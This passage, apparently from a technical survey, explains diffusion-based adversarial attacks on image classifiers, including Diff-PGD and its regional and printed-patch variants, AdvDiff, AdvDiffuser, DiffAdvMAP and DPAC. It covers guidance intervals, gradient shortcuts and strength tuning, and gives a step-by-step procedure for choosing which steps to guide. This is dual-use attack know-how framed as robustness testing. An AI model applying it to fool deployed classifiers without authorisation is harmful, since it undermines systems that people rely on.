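The regional version, Diff-rPGD, changes only the pixels where a mask $M$ equals 1. (AdvDiffuser's mask works the other way round and is close to 1 where the photograph should stay.) Let $R$ be one denoising step, and let $q(x_j \mid x^i)$ be a copy of the current image with the right amount of noise for step $j$. SDEdit then becomes

$$x_j \leftarrow M \odot R(x_{j+1}) + (1-M) \odot q(x_j \mid x^i), \qquad j = K-1, \dots, 0.$$

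After every denoising step, the algorithm replaces the diffusion model's output outside the region with a noised copy of the photograph. The model therefore has the correct surroundings at each step and can match the region to them. The pixels outside the region end up identical to the photograph's, as with ScoreAdv's blending. The PGD step also changes only the pixels inside the region.

Xue and colleagues tested Diff-rPGD and regional PGD on the same random square, which covered 16% of the image. In the examples they show, Diff-rPGD's regions blended in better.

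Its mask, unlike AdvDiffuser's, does not depend on the target classifier, so a tester can attack several classifiers on the same regions. The tester can also attack only the background and leave the whole object untouched, which protects the true label about as well as a diffusion attack can.

For attacks that also change the style of a region, Xue and colleagues first transfer a style from another picture, ignoring the target classifier, and then run Diff-rPGD on the result. An earlier method, AdvCam, optimizes style, attack and realism together, so the attacker has to balance several losses. Separating the stages avoids this. The bound then has to be centred on the styled image, but the printed algorithm centres it on the original photograph, which would undo most of the styling.

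The version for printed patches drops the distance bound. It averages the loss over random positions, backgrounds, sizes (0.8 to 1.2 times the original) and brightness levels (0.5 to 1.5 times) so that the patch still works when photographed. Xue and colleagues printed two patches and photographed them with a phone. A patch that began as an image of a green apple made the classifier label a computer mouse "artichoke", and one that began as an image of a cat made it label a backpack "Yorkshire terrier", the label they had chosen.

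Both also worked from ten other camera positions, but two objects are too few to estimate a success rate. A patch like this puts a second recognizable object in the picture. If the classifier had output "apple", that label would arguably have been correct, so an untargeted test with such patches should specify in advance which labels count as wrong.

### Replacing the Jacobian by a constant

Sending the gradient back through the denoising steps takes a lot of memory, because the computer must keep the intermediate results of every step. Xue and colleagues therefore tried replacing $J$ by a constant $c$:

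$$\nabla_{x^i} L(f(x_0^i), y) \approx c\,\nabla_{x_0^i} L(f(x_0^i), y).$$

The attack still runs SDEdit, but it computes the gradient only as far back as the denoised image and applies that gradient to the input. Any positive $c$ gives the same update, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component.

This is the same kind of shortcut as AdvDiff's update of the starting noise and the "skip gradient" in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*. It is better justified in Diff-PGD, where the chain has only two or three steps and the image starts with little noise. In the Gaussian calculation, $J$ scales broad changes by 0.97, so treating it as a constant is nearly correct for them, but it is wrong by a factor of about 17 for fine patterns. The attack therefore wastes part of its distance budget on patterns that the next run of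 SDEdit removes. Later iterations can correct for this because the loss still depends on the denoised image.

Xue and colleagues measured both versions with 10 iterations on one RTX A6000 graphics card:

| Version | Denoising steps | Memory | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 2 | about 18 GB | 8 |
| Constant | 2 | about 4 GB | 4 |
| Full gradient | 3 | about 20 GB | 10 |
| Constant | 3 | about 4 GB | 5 |

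They summarize the saving as 50% of the time and 75% of the memory, though the table shows a slightly larger memory saving. Since success stayed near 100%, the constant is a sensible default for attacks on ordinary classifiers. It is riskier for showing that a defended classifier is robust, because the attack may fail only because the gradient is approximate. A tester should therefore repeat the failed cases with the full gradient.

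Diff-PGD also draws only one sample of noise per iteration, so its gradient depends partly on chance. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tested different numbers of draws in a related attack, PGDTransfer. Averaging over five draws made the images substantially better at fooling all the other classifiers and defences in the test, while ten draws added little and took much longer. The same ablation varied the number of denoising steps. One was too few, three gave most of the benefit, and five improved some results slightly but took much more computation. This supports the three steps Xue and colleagues chose, but suggests that an attack of this kind could be stronger with more than one draw.

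### Cost and control compared with guidance at every step

Each iteration of Diff-PGD uses one classifier gradient and $K$ denoising steps. With $K=3$, 10 iterations take 10 classifier gradients and 33 runs of the denoising network, including 3 for the final SDEdit. Computing the full gradient adds 30 backward passes through the network.

Dai and colleagues ran AdvDiff on ImageNet with five passes of 200 steps, which requires about 1,000 classifier gradients and 2,000 noise predictions, since classifier-free guidance makes two predictions per step. AdvDiffuser's 400 steps need 800 predictions and up to 10,000 classifier gradients. But guidance at every step uses less memory per gradient, because the gradient doesn't pass through the denoising network. Diff-PGD also saves this memory when the constant replaces $J$.

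Much of the saving comes from starting near a finished picture. Diff-PGD needs a labelled photograph for every image it makes, so unlike AdvDiff, it can't generate a new scene or fill a gap in the test set. But it gives the tester a fixed bound on $x^n$, exact control over which region changes, and a dataset label that small changes are unlikely to invalidate.

The label of $x_0^n$ is less certain when the noise is stronger. At 20% of the schedule, the denoiser has to reconstruct the texture of fur or feathers from its training, without being given the breed or species in the photograph. People should check labels in fine-grained classes even when the picture as a whole has hardly changed.

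SDEdit can also produce adversarial images without a gradient. *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (2026) presents *AdvDiffEdit*, which uses only the label the classifier returns and so suits a classifier behind a public interface. The attacker tries different random seeds at a given noise strength until an edit changes the label, then reduces the strength of the edit and of the diffusion model's guidance. But an edit can change the classifier's label by changing the object itself, and the search would still accept it. Every successful edit therefore needs the same check as an image generated from noise, to confirm that its true label hasn't changed.

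### DiffAdvMAP's posterior formulation

Diff-PGD needs a different algorithm for each task. It adds a mask to attack a region of the image and drops the bound for printed patches. In *DiffAdvMAP*, Pan, Chen and Zhang (2025) object that each existing diffusion attack is designed for specific conditions, and they propose one framework for all of these conditions. They treat an adversarial image as a sample from a posterior distribution, which is the distribution of natural images conditioned on the attacker's requirements.

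The framework has three ingredients. A diffusion model trained on real images provides the prior, which favours natural images. An adversarial constraint makes the classifier err, and a reconstruction constraint adapts the attack to the task. If $A$ stands for the classifier making the desired error and $r$ for the content the image has to reproduce, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of the general form

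$$p(x \mid A, r) \propto p(x)\; p(A \mid x)\; p(r \mid x).$$

This resembles the formula of Zhang and colleagues, but their distance distribution requires fine-tuning a diffusion model on each photograph. A separate reconstruction term makes it possible to use the same diffusion model for every photograph.

A formula with a reconstruction term can also cover several tasks. If $r$ is a whole photograph, the attack makes a variation of it. If $r$ is only the part outside a mask, the attack fills in the masked region. If the term is absent, the attack generates an image from scratch, and the true label has to come from something else, such as a conditional model.

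This flexibility requires balancing the terms against each other. Diff-PGD keeps $x^n$ within its bound however strong the classifier's gradient is, but a strong enough adversarial term can outweigh a reconstruction term that only lowers the probability of distant images. Xue and colleagues separated style from attack to avoid this kind of balancing.

### Sampling from the posterior or finding its maximum

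The "MAP" in DiffAdvMAP stands for maximum a posteriori, the single most probable image under the posterior, but Pan and colleagues describe their method as sampling, which has a different aim. Zhang, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg (2025) point out in *Local MAP Sampling for Diffusion Models* that in image restoration, a user who wants the most accurate reconstruction doesn't need to cover the whole posterior. Their method solves a series of small maximization problems during denoising.

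The difference matters for flipped labels. In the one-dimensional example, where people draw the boundary at 0 and the smooth classifier draws it at $-0.5$, 42% of the successes from sampling with targeted guidance at a scale of 1 were flips. The maximum of the same density solves

$$-(x+2) + \frac{4}{1+e^{4(x+0.5)}} = 0,$$

which gives $x \approx -0.40$. That point lies between the two boundaries, so it is a real error and not a flip. The most probable image that satisfies the attacker tends to be the one that departs least from its true class, whereas samples also include images far beyond the classifier's boundary. The protection depends on the scale, though. Above about 4.2, the maximum itself moves past 0 and becomes a flip.

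Maximizing probability gives one image for each set of requirements, which works well for checking whether a classifier makes any error near a photograph. Sampling is better for finding varied errors. When an image has many pixels, the most probable version can also be unnaturally plain. For example, the most probable value of Gaussian noise is a uniform grey, which almost no sample resembles.

### The case for DiffAdvMAP

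Pan and colleagues tested DiffAdvMAP on ImageNet and claim a better trade-off between image quality, flexibility and transfer to other classifiers than earlier unrestricted attacks. In their lay summary for the conference ICML, they say that the method beats existing ones on all three. This is a stronger claim, because a method can achieve a better trade-off while doing worse on one measure.

Neither summary gives figures, and flexibility has no standard measure. Its benefit is mainly practical, since one framework is easier to maintain than several. The claims about quality and transfer can be tested, but a fair test must use the same photographs and the same limit on changes for every attack. Each pixel value in Diff-PGD's $x^n$ can change by at most 16 levels, so an attack without that limit could transfer better just because it changes more of the picture.

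## Choosing the steps to guide and what the classifier is shown

Diff-PGD gives the target classifier a denoised picture at every iteration. AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser take a gradient at each denoising step, including the early ones. In those early steps the picture is mostly noise, so an ordinary classifier's gradient is a poor guide to the finished picture. Late in sampling, the classifier can recognize the picture, but little of the content can still change, and few steps remain to smooth any pattern the gradient adds.

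### When guidance could work

Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, measured how much noise an ordinary classifier tolerates. They trained two copies of a small network to recognize the attribute "female" in 64×64-pixel CelebA photographs, one on clean images and one on noised images, and tested both on photographs noised with a 400-step schedule. The copy trained on clean images had fallen to chance accuracy before step 100. At step 100, the image still has a weight of 0.88 and the noise 0.48, so a person could probably still make out the face. The 1,000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues reaches that noise level at about step 157.

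*FreeDoM* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) steers a diffusion model with ready-made networks and divides sampling into three stages, based on when the content of the picture forms. In the "chaotic" stage, the model's estimate of the finished image is too blurred for guidance to do anything useful. Most of the content appears in the "semantic" stage, and little changes in the "refinement" stage. The boundaries depend on the diffusion model, and Yu and colleagues set them by experiment. For ImageNet, the semantic stage runs from step 800 to step 300, according to Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*.

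Sampling counts down from step 1,000, so these figures suggest that the content has settled by step 300, well before an ordinary classifier can recognize the noisy picture at around step 157. The comparison is rough because it combines small faces with larger ImageNet pictures, which may stay recognizable under more noise. But this gap would explain why direct guidance from an ordinary classifier so often produces hidden perturbations, since mostly fine detail can still change by the time the classifier recognizes the picture.

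### The intervals in AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser

Dai and colleagues varied the guided timesteps in AdvDiff on ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the target. They measured the attack success rate and the Inception Score, which is high for varied images that an Inception network labels confidently. They concluded from this test that early guidance is ineffective.

Dai and colleagues' supplement lists unexplained intervals, (0, 0.5] for MNIST and (0, 0.2] for ImageNet, which may come from this test. They label the intervals "noise sampling", a term they otherwise use for updating the starting noise, which happens once per pass and needs no interval. The numbers are more likely to be fractions of the timestep, which counts down to zero, than fractions counted from the start of sampling, because the latter would cover the steps that the test found ineffective. Guidance would then apply only in the last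 half of sampling for MNIST and the last fifth for ImageNet, but the printed algorithms guide every step.

The choice of which steps to guide makes a large difference to the attack. Both versions of AdvDiff scale the gradient roughly in proportion to $\beta_t$. With Ho and colleagues' schedule and gradients of equal size, the last half of the steps supplies 25% of the total push and the last fifth only 4%. Someone who guides every step with the published scale may therefore be running a much stronger attack than Dai and colleagues did. Guiding only the last fifth would also reduce the number of classifier gradients needed on ImageNet from about 1,000 per image to about 200.

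AdvDiffuser has no stated interval, but its rule of skipping PGD when the label is already wrong probably creates one. An ImageNet classifier choosing at random among 1,000 labels will almost never pick the true one, so the attack should do nothing at most early steps. This is an inference from the algorithm, and Chen and colleagues do not report testing it. If it is right, AdvDiffuser hardly ever uses its largest PGD radii. If the attack became active only in the last fifth of sampling, its maximum radius would be about 0.004, compared with 0.02 at the first step.

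The face experiment may behave differently because the target classifier has only two labels. It could easily give nearly all noise the same label. PGD would then run from the first step when that label is the requested gender, but would skip the early steps when the other gender is requested. Logging the number of PGD iterations at each step would show whether this happens.

### Training a classifier on noisy images

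The most direct remedy is a classifier trained on noisy images. *GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald et al., 2024) compared one with an ordinary classifier on SportBalls, a set of synthetic images that each show one of four sports balls on a white background. Both were over 99% accurate on clean images. Across all noise levels, the noise-trained classifier was 64.1% accurate and the ordinary one 26.7%, compared with 25% for guessing.

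They also measured the angle between the guidance at neighbouring steps. The noise-trained classifier's guidance kept a fairly consistent direction, but the ordinary classifier's guidance vectors were almost at right angles to each other, as random vectors in a high-dimensional space would be. Guidance moves the image further when its direction is consistent. A hundred pushes of length 1 move the image by 100 if they all point the same way, but by only about 10 if their directions are random.

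An attack needs the guiding classifier to imitate the target's mistakes. One can train it on noised images, each labelled with the target's output for the clean version. The imitation will lose some of the mistakes, and a result by Shen and colleagues indicates which. They prove that if a loss is never larger than $C$, averaging it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives a function whose slope is at most about $0.8\,C/\sigma$. This limit is $0.83\,C$ halfway through the schedule of Ho and colleagues and $8\,C$ when $\sigma$ has fallen to 0.1. Very small regions of error therefore have little effect on the gradient until late in sampling. Early guidance from this classifier should favour errors that cover a wide range of similar pictures, so it is a poor way to find hidden perturbations but possibly a good way to find natural errors.

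Shen and colleagues also started from a random background and took 1,000 gradient steps toward "cock" or "goldfinch" without a diffusion model. The noise-trained classifier's gradients produced something resembling the bird, but those of an ordinary ResNet-50 did not.

### Showing the classifier an estimate of the clean image

The other approach keeps the classifier unchanged but replaces its noisy input with the clean estimate $\hat{x}_0$ that DDIM computes from the predicted noise. By Tweedie's formula, an ideal network's estimate equals $\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]$, the average of all the clean images that could have led to $x_t$. Early in sampling, those images differ widely, so the estimate is blurred.

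Halfway through the schedule, the clean image has a weight of 0.28 and the noise 0.96. If a pixel's noisy value is 0.90 and the network predicts noise of 0.80, the clean estimate is $(0.90 - 0.96 \times 0.80)/0.28 = 0.47$. A prediction of 0.70 would give 0.81 instead, so an error of 0.10 in the noise changes the pixel estimate by 0.34, on a scale from $-1$ to 1. At step 200 the same error would change it by only 0.07.

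Even a perfect estimate doesn't give the right gradient. The correct guidance averages the classifier's probability over all the possible clean images, but this method averages the images first and then classifies the result:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log \mathbb{E}\big[p_f(\tilde y \mid x_0)\,\big|\,x_t\big] \quad\text{becomes}\quad \nabla_{x_t}\log p_f\big(\tilde y \mid \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]\big).$$

In the one-dimensional example, at the noised value of $-0.63$, the correct gradient for a negative is 0.57 and the classifier's direct gradient is 2.51. If the estimate uses the negative label, it is $-2.0$, a typical negative, and the gradient is 1.28, about half the direct value but more than twice the correct one. Without the label, the estimate is $-0.89$, which falls between the two classes. The gradient is then 4.3, while the correct value without the label is about 0.8. An attack with a conditional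 model should therefore compute the estimate from the conditional noise prediction, as Collins and colleagues do.

In the SportBalls experiment, Vaeth and colleagues tried the estimate with and without ADAM, a rule from neural-network training that keeps a running average of the gradients and rescales it by their recent size. In the table, accuracy is the share of images that the guiding classifier gave the requested label:

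| Classifier's input | ADAM | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: FID | Noise-trained: accuracy | Noise-trained: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy image | No | 15.6% | 126.5 | 96.9% | 26.6 |
| Noisy image | Yes | 15.6% | 127.5 | 92.2% | 26.6 |
| Clean estimate | No | 39.1% | 103.3 | 81.3% | 38.1 |
| Clean estimate | Yes | 85.9% | 24.3 | 78.1% | 34.5 |

The ordinary classifier needed both ADAM and the estimate. ADAM alone made the direction of its guidance steadier but did not change the accuracy, so steadiness doesn't help if the direction is wrong. The noise-trained classifier did worse with the estimate. Each cell is based on only 64 images, too few for small differences in FID to be meaningful, but the drop from about 103 to 24 is too large to dismiss.

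In the 2025 study by Vaeth and colleagues, showing an ordinary classifier the diffusion model's estimate of the clean image restored its accuracy on noised photographs of faces. Its gradients still changed more between neighbouring noise levels than those of a classifier trained on noisy images. A plain running average of the gradients closed most of that gap, while ADAM made them less stable as the noise increased. But averaging necessarily makes neighbouring gradients more similar, so their similarity is not evidence that they point in the right direction.

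The average also starts from zero, which Vaeth and colleagues intended because the first gradients are unreliable. With their larger averaging weight of 0.99, a constant gradient reaches only 10% of its full strength after 10 steps and 63% after 100. In a 50-step sampler it would never pass 40%, so an attacker who copies this setting into a short sampler will mostly weaken the attack. VENOM's momentum is the same kind of average, so its weight should also suit the number of steps.

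Using the estimate also takes more memory and time because, as in Diff-PGD, the gradient passes back through the denoising network. In *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023) call the gradient through the clean estimate "forward guidance". They found that it sometimes kept the image realistic but did not satisfy part of the request, so they added "backward guidance", which takes several gradient steps on the clean estimate itself. These steps take less computation because they don't need a gradient through the denoising network. If they change the estimate by $\Delta$, the method subtracts $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\,\Delta$ from the predicted noise so that the sampler moves toward the changed image.

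With an ordinary classifier, backward guidance would amount to an attack on the clean estimate with no distance limit, and it would probably produce the same hidden perturbations as PGD. Bansal and colleagues did not test this. They guided images with text, face recognition, segmentation maps and object detectors. They ran only one experiment with class labels, and it used Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-trained classifier on the noisy images.

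Shen and colleagues tested an ordinary classifier, ResNet-50, using its gradient on the clean estimate to guide an ImageNet diffusion model toward "indigo bird". The classifier's loss oscillated early in sampling and then fell quickly. It fell even in a run they count as a failure because the image did not show the requested class. An attacker wants this result, provided the image still shows its true label, but cannot use a low loss alone to distinguish a successful attack from an image whose true label has changed.

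### Repeating steps with time travel

Time travel, which Bansal and colleagues call self-recurrence, gives the sampler several tries at the same noise level. After a guided step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$, the sampler adds noise back,

$$x_t' = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}\;\varepsilon,$$

and takes the guided step again. Here $t-1$ stands for the next step the sampler visits. The image keeps part of what the guidance changed, and the denoising network gets another chance to make the rest of the picture fit.

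Yu and colleagues found that faces did not need time travel, the repeating of sampling steps. On ImageNet, guidance without it often produced images that had little to do with the request, which they attribute to the diffusion model's greater freedom on such varied data. Repeating steps fixed this in their examples. They also found that repetition hardly mattered in the chaotic and refinement stages, so FreeDoM repeats only the steps in the semantic stage. In one comparison on the same graphics card, FreeDoM took about 84 seconds per image, compared with about 40 minutes for Universal Guidance.

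Time travel still takes a lot of computation. With 100 sampling steps and ten tries at each step between timesteps 800 and 300, the sampler takes about 550 guided steps. A comparison with an attack that doesn't repeat steps should therefore allow both methods the same number of classifier gradients.

Repeating steps should also make hidden perturbations harder to preserve. At step 300 of the same 100-step sampler, each return adds noise with a standard deviation of about 31 brightness levels, far larger than a typical hidden perturbation. But if guidance continues after the last repeated step, the classifier's gradient can add a fine pattern over the remaining 30 steps. An attacker who wants visible changes may have to stop guidance when the semantic stage ends and accept a lower success rate. Yu and colleagues judged the refinement stage by visible content, so their result doesn't show whether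 time travel during that stage would remove such patterns.

### Normalising the gradient

The length of a classifier's gradient can vary a lot between steps and between classifiers, so one guidance scale may be too weak at one step and too strong at another. In *GradCheck*, Vaeth and colleagues divide the gradient $g_t$ by its length and tie the size of the push to the denoised mean:

$$\mu_t' = \mu_t + s\,\Sigma_t\,\|\mu_t\|\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}.$$

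This let them use one scale, $s = 0.04$, in all their experiments.

Normalising the gradient makes the choice of steps more important, because a meaningless early gradient gets the same length as an informative one. A normalised gradient also keeps its full length after the attack has succeeded, whereas an unnormalised log-probability gradient would shrink, so normalised guidance needs a stopping rule like AdvDiffuser's.

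Shen and colleagues use a different rule, the Polyak step size, which multiplies the gradient by $\|\varepsilon_\theta\|/\|g_t\|^2$. A gradient one-tenth as long moves the image ten times as far. This helps when guidance stalls because the gradient is small, but the gradient also becomes very small when the classifier is almost certain of the adversarial label. Without a limit on how far each step can move the image, the rule could ruin an image that already fools the classifier.

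Their method combines the Polyak rule with random augmentation, which averages the gradient over shifted, resized, recoloured and partly covered copies of the clean estimate. Built on FreeDoM, it raised the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their text prompts, from 25.9 to 27.7 on ImageNet, and improved the FID of text-guided faces from 46.1 to 41.3. These results do not separate the effects of the two changes. To avoid rewarding adversarial images, Shen and colleagues scored the ImageNet pictures with a larger CLIP model than the one used for guidance. Testers can likewise use a second model to screen for flipped labels before people check the images.

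The analysis by Shen and colleagues is also relevant to how guidance strength should change over time. They show that, under certain smoothness conditions, the loss falls reliably once each denoising step changes the picture only a little. The step size in their proof is proportional to $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, which rises from 0.04 at step 800 to 0.63 at step 300 and almost 1 at the end, whereas AdvDiff's factor $\sigma_t^2$ falls throughout. The sizes of the two factors are not comparable because they multiply different gradients. Still, the analysis gives little support for concentrating an ordinary classifier's guidance in the first steps.

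### Guiding a model that works on compressed images

With a latent diffusion model, the classifier needs a decoded picture. Yu et al. and Bansal et al. both estimate the clean code first, then decode that estimate for the guiding network. The decoder was trained on clean codes, so decoding the noisy code directly would give the classifier a picture with the decoder's errors on top of the noise.

Stable Diffusion represents a 512×512 colour image with 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432 pixel values, so changing one number affects a whole patch of pixels. The attack therefore has less control over individual pixels, though the decoder can still produce fine patterns.

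In pixel space, AdvDiff adds its last guidance update to the finished image and no later step smooths it, whereas in a latent model the update still passes through the decoder. Limiting the distance between latent codes also doesn't set a fixed limit on pixel changes, so testers who need a pixel limit have to measure the pixel distance on the decoded image.

A guidance interval chosen for a pixel-space model may not suit a latent model, or vice versa. At the same fraction of the schedule, a latent code and an image can be in very different states, and latent models often use a different noise schedule. AdvDiff's two intervals were used with different datasets and different kinds of model, so they do not show that ImageNet itself needs later guidance than MNIST.

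### A procedure for choosing the interval

1. Take a few hundred photographs that the target classifier labels correctly, noise them to about 20 levels, and record the accuracy at each level. Use the same kind of input as the attack will, whether noisy images or clean estimates. Leave guidance off where accuracy is close to guessing. If the estimate uses the true label, accuracy may be high even when nothing of the photograph remains, because the diffusion model fills in the class. In that case, check instead whether the gradients at neighbouring steps point in similar directions.
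2. Generate some images without guidance and save the partly denoised state at several steps. Finish each saved state several times with fresh noise. Where the results still differ in what they show, guidance can still change the content.
3. To get visible changes, guide the steps that pass both checks. If none do, switch to the clean estimate or expect mostly hidden perturbations.
4. Try a few intervals around this one from the same starting noise. Adjust the guidance scale so that the total push stays about equal, or the widest interval will also be the strongest attack.
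5. Have people label a sample from each interval, then fix the choice before the real test. When comparing classifiers, allow the same number of trial runs for each, since some tolerate more noise than others.

These signs suggest a bad choice:

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Gradients at neighbouring steps are almost at right angles | Guidance starts too early for this input |
| The layout differs from the unguided image, but the classifier is right as often as before | Most of the push comes before the classifier can recognize the picture |
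| The difference from the unguided image looks like fine static, and a slight resize restores the correct label | Guidance comes too late to change the content |
| The adversarial label appears during sampling but is gone from the finished image | Guidance ends too early |
| People see the adversarial class in the finished image | Guidance covers too much of the semantic stage or is too strong |

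## Setting the guidance strength

After choosing which steps to guide, an attacker has to set the guidance strength at each one. If the guidance is too weak, the classifier labels most of the images correctly. If it is too strong, the classifier may fail only because the images are damaged, and such failures are poor evidence about the classifier's robustness.

### What one step gains and costs

An unguided DDPM step draws the next image from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ for each pixel value. Suppose the gradient $g$ of the adversarial label's log-probability is constant near $\mu$. Guidance at scale $s$ multiplies the Gaussian by $e^{s\,g^\top x}$. As in the derivation of classifier guidance, this moves the mean by $s\,v\,g$ and leaves the variance unchanged. On average, the adversarial label's log-probability rises by

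$$g^\top (s\,v\,g) = s\,v\,|g|^2.$$

The cost is how far the guided step departs from the unguided one. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of the two densities over draws from the guided step. For two Gaussians with the same variance, it is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance:

$$\frac{|s\,v\,g|^2}{2v} = \frac{s^2\,v\,|g|^2}{2}.$$

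The gain grows linearly with $s$, while the penalty grows quadratically. With $v=0.01$ and $|g|=5$, a scale of 0.7 gives a gain of 0.175 and a penalty of 0.061. That gain multiplies the label's probability by about 1.2. A scale of 10 gives a gain of 2.5, about 14 times as large, and a penalty of 12.5, about 200 times as large. The gain and penalty are equal at $s=2$, whatever the variance and gradient.

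This calculation holds only if the gradient stays about constant over the distance the image moves, which is 0.035 at $s=0.7$ and 0.5 at $s=10$. A log-probability also can't rise above zero. If the classifier already gives the adversarial label a probability of 0.3, its log-probability can rise by at most 1.2, not the predicted 2.5. Real gains therefore flatten as the scale rises. They also apply to the noisy image at that step, and later denoising may remove them.

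The divergence formula doesn't apply to DDIM, whose steps have no variance. Any shift there gives an image that the unguided step could not have produced, so the divergence is infinite. The same is true of DDPM's last step, which adds no noise. Even where the formula applies, two shifts with the same divergence can look very different. For example, one may add static while the other slightly reshapes a mushroom's cap.

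### The cost of a whole run

Many weak pushes incur a smaller total penalty than one strong push. Ten steps like the one above, each at $s=1$, gain 2.5 in total and incur a penalty of 1.25, a tenth of the penalty for a single step at $s=10$. This holds only if the pushes point in a consistent direction and the denoising between them doesn't undo their effect.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DPAC*, derive the continuous-time version, in which the total divergence $D$ is half the integral of the squared push, measured relative to the sampler's noise. Under some smoothness assumptions, they also show that

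$$\sqrt{\mathrm{FID}} \le K\sqrt{D} + e,$$

where the FID compares guided with unguided images, $K$ is a constant and $e$ is the error from treating the image features as Gaussian. With fixed gradients, $D$ grows with $s^2$, so the limit on FID eventually does too. The inequality can't identify a safe scale, because nobody knows $K$ for a real model.

The divergence also limits how successful an attack can be. If the classifier gives the wanted label to a share $p_0$ of the unguided images and a share $p_1$ of the guided ones, then

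$$D \ge p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}.$$

Raising the share of images that get the label from 0.1% to 99% takes a divergence of at least 6.8. Generating images without guidance until one gets the label by chance comes close to this minimum, with a divergence of $\ln 1000 = 6.9$. In principle, a successful attack needs very little divergence. Real attacks produce more because an ordinary classifier's gradient is unreliable while the image is noisy.

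The same inequality helps explain why AdvDiffuser's published radii looked too small for its results. A push of length $s\beta_t$ against noise of variance $\beta_t$ adds at most $s^2\beta_t/2$ to the divergence. The $\beta_t$ add up to about 10 on the schedule assumed earlier, so with the CIFAR-10 setting of $s=0.1$ the total divergence is at most about 0.05. For AdvDiffuser to reach its 88% to 90% success with so little divergence, the robust classifiers would already have to mislabel about three-quarters of the images from the same procedure without PGD. That is hard to believe, so the radius is probably a distance per pixel value, as suggested earlier.

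### AdvDiff's tests and failure cases

Dai and colleagues varied the step scale $s$, the starting-noise scale $a$ and the number of passes $N$ on ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the target, and measured the success rate and the Inception Score. Both scales strongly affected the success rate. More passes raised the success rate against an accurate classifier but lowered image quality. Guidance at the denoising steps alone was enough for a high success rate, so they recommend a small $N$.

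In their supplement, Dai and colleagues show that very high scales make the images noisy. With $s=10$ the textures are noisy, and with $a=10$ the whole image can be noisy. They acknowledge that AdvDiff is sensitive to both scales, but say its performance changes little within a suitable range, which depends on the diffusion model. A smaller scale gives better images but slows generation.

The one-step formula suggests why a large $a$ damages the images so much. With a starting noise variance of about 1 and a gradient of length 5, the formula gives 3.1 at the ImageNet setting of $a=0.5$ and 1,250 at $a=10$. If the four shifts in a run with $N=5$ all point the same way, this value rises from 3.1 to 50 at $a=0.5$. Increasing $N$ can therefore harm the images in the same way as increasing $a$.

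The Inception Score is a doubtful measure of image quality here, because an attack that also fools the Inception network lowers the score even if the images look fine, a problem Dai and colleagues acknowledge. In their results, untargeted AdvDiff fooled Inception v3 on 42.7% of images and scored 220.8, while the targeted version fooled it on 14.9% and scored 343.8. A falling score at higher guidance scales may therefore mean worse images, more attacks that transfer to Inception, or both.

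Huang and Tang ran a similar test for ScoreAdv, again on ResNet-50, but measured image quality with FID. A larger step scale raised the success rate but eventually degraded the images. The starting-noise scale mattered less, which they attribute to the scale having no effect in a single pass. Another likely reason is that the starting noise has little influence in DDPM sampling.

### Curves of success against quality

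Comparing attacks at a single setting can favour whichever has the better-chosen scale. Chen and colleagues avoided this for AdvDiffuser by varying each attack's strength and plotting image quality against success rate, from about 40% to 100%. They attacked the robust ImageNet ResNet-50 of Engstrom and colleagues. At the same success rate, AdvDiffuser's images had lower FID and LPIPS and higher SSIM than those of the competing attacks. AdvDiffuser did not do better on the largest change to any pixel value, which it was not designed to limit.

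These curves are stronger evidence than a single row of a table, but they cover only one classifier. The quality measurements also appear to include only successful attacks. At a success rate of 40%, those would be the 40% of photographs that need the least change, so quality may seem to fall faster with strength than it does for any given photograph. Measuring all the images, including failed attacks, would avoid this and keep the number of images constant, which matters because FID tends to be higher for smaller sets.

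### Systematic tests from 2025 and 2026

Lee and colleagues varied the guidance scale twentyfold, using the same starting noise for every run. They used a latent diffusion model with 200 DDIM steps, guided the last 40, and generated 1,300 images of 100 ImageNet classes. They targeted ResNet-50, with the next class in ImageNet's numbering as the adversarial label. They compared their own version of AdvDiff with DPAC, which removes the part of the classifier's gradient that lies along the diffusion model's score. They say this part changes the density of the images most directly, so removing it should preserve quality.

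| Scale | AdvDiff success | AdvDiff FID | AdvDiff energy | DPAC success | DPAC FID | DPAC energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 35.35 | 10.0 | 50.1% | 35.74 | 3.38 |
| 1 | 100.0% | 34.98 | 40.0 | 97.9% | 34.58 | 13.50 |
| 2 | 100.0% | 34.66 | 160.0 | 100.0% | 33.90 | 54.02 |
| 5 | 100.0% | 39.90 | 1,000.0 | 99.9% | 35.09 | 337.61 |
| 10 | 100.0% | 69.37 | 4,000.0 | 99.6% | 44.89 | 1,350.43 |

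For the AdvDiff version, attack success reaches 100% at a scale of 1, and FID stays nearly flat up to 2. Scales above 2 only make the images worse. The Inception Score starts falling sooner, from 33.3 at the lowest scale to 30.7 at 2 and 20.6 at 10. The table has no row for a scale of zero, so it doesn't show how much of the FID comes from the diffusion model itself.

Lee and colleagues conclude that DPAC avoids the collapse at high scales and uses about 66% less energy, meaning the summed squares of the pushes. The energy values suggest a different explanation. Forty pushes of length $s$ have a sum of squares of exactly $40s^2$, which matches the AdvDiff column. If the pushes instead rise from 0 to $s$ in equal increments, the sum is

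$$s^2\sum_{k=0}^{39}\left(\frac{k}{39}\right)^2 = 13.504\,s^2,$$

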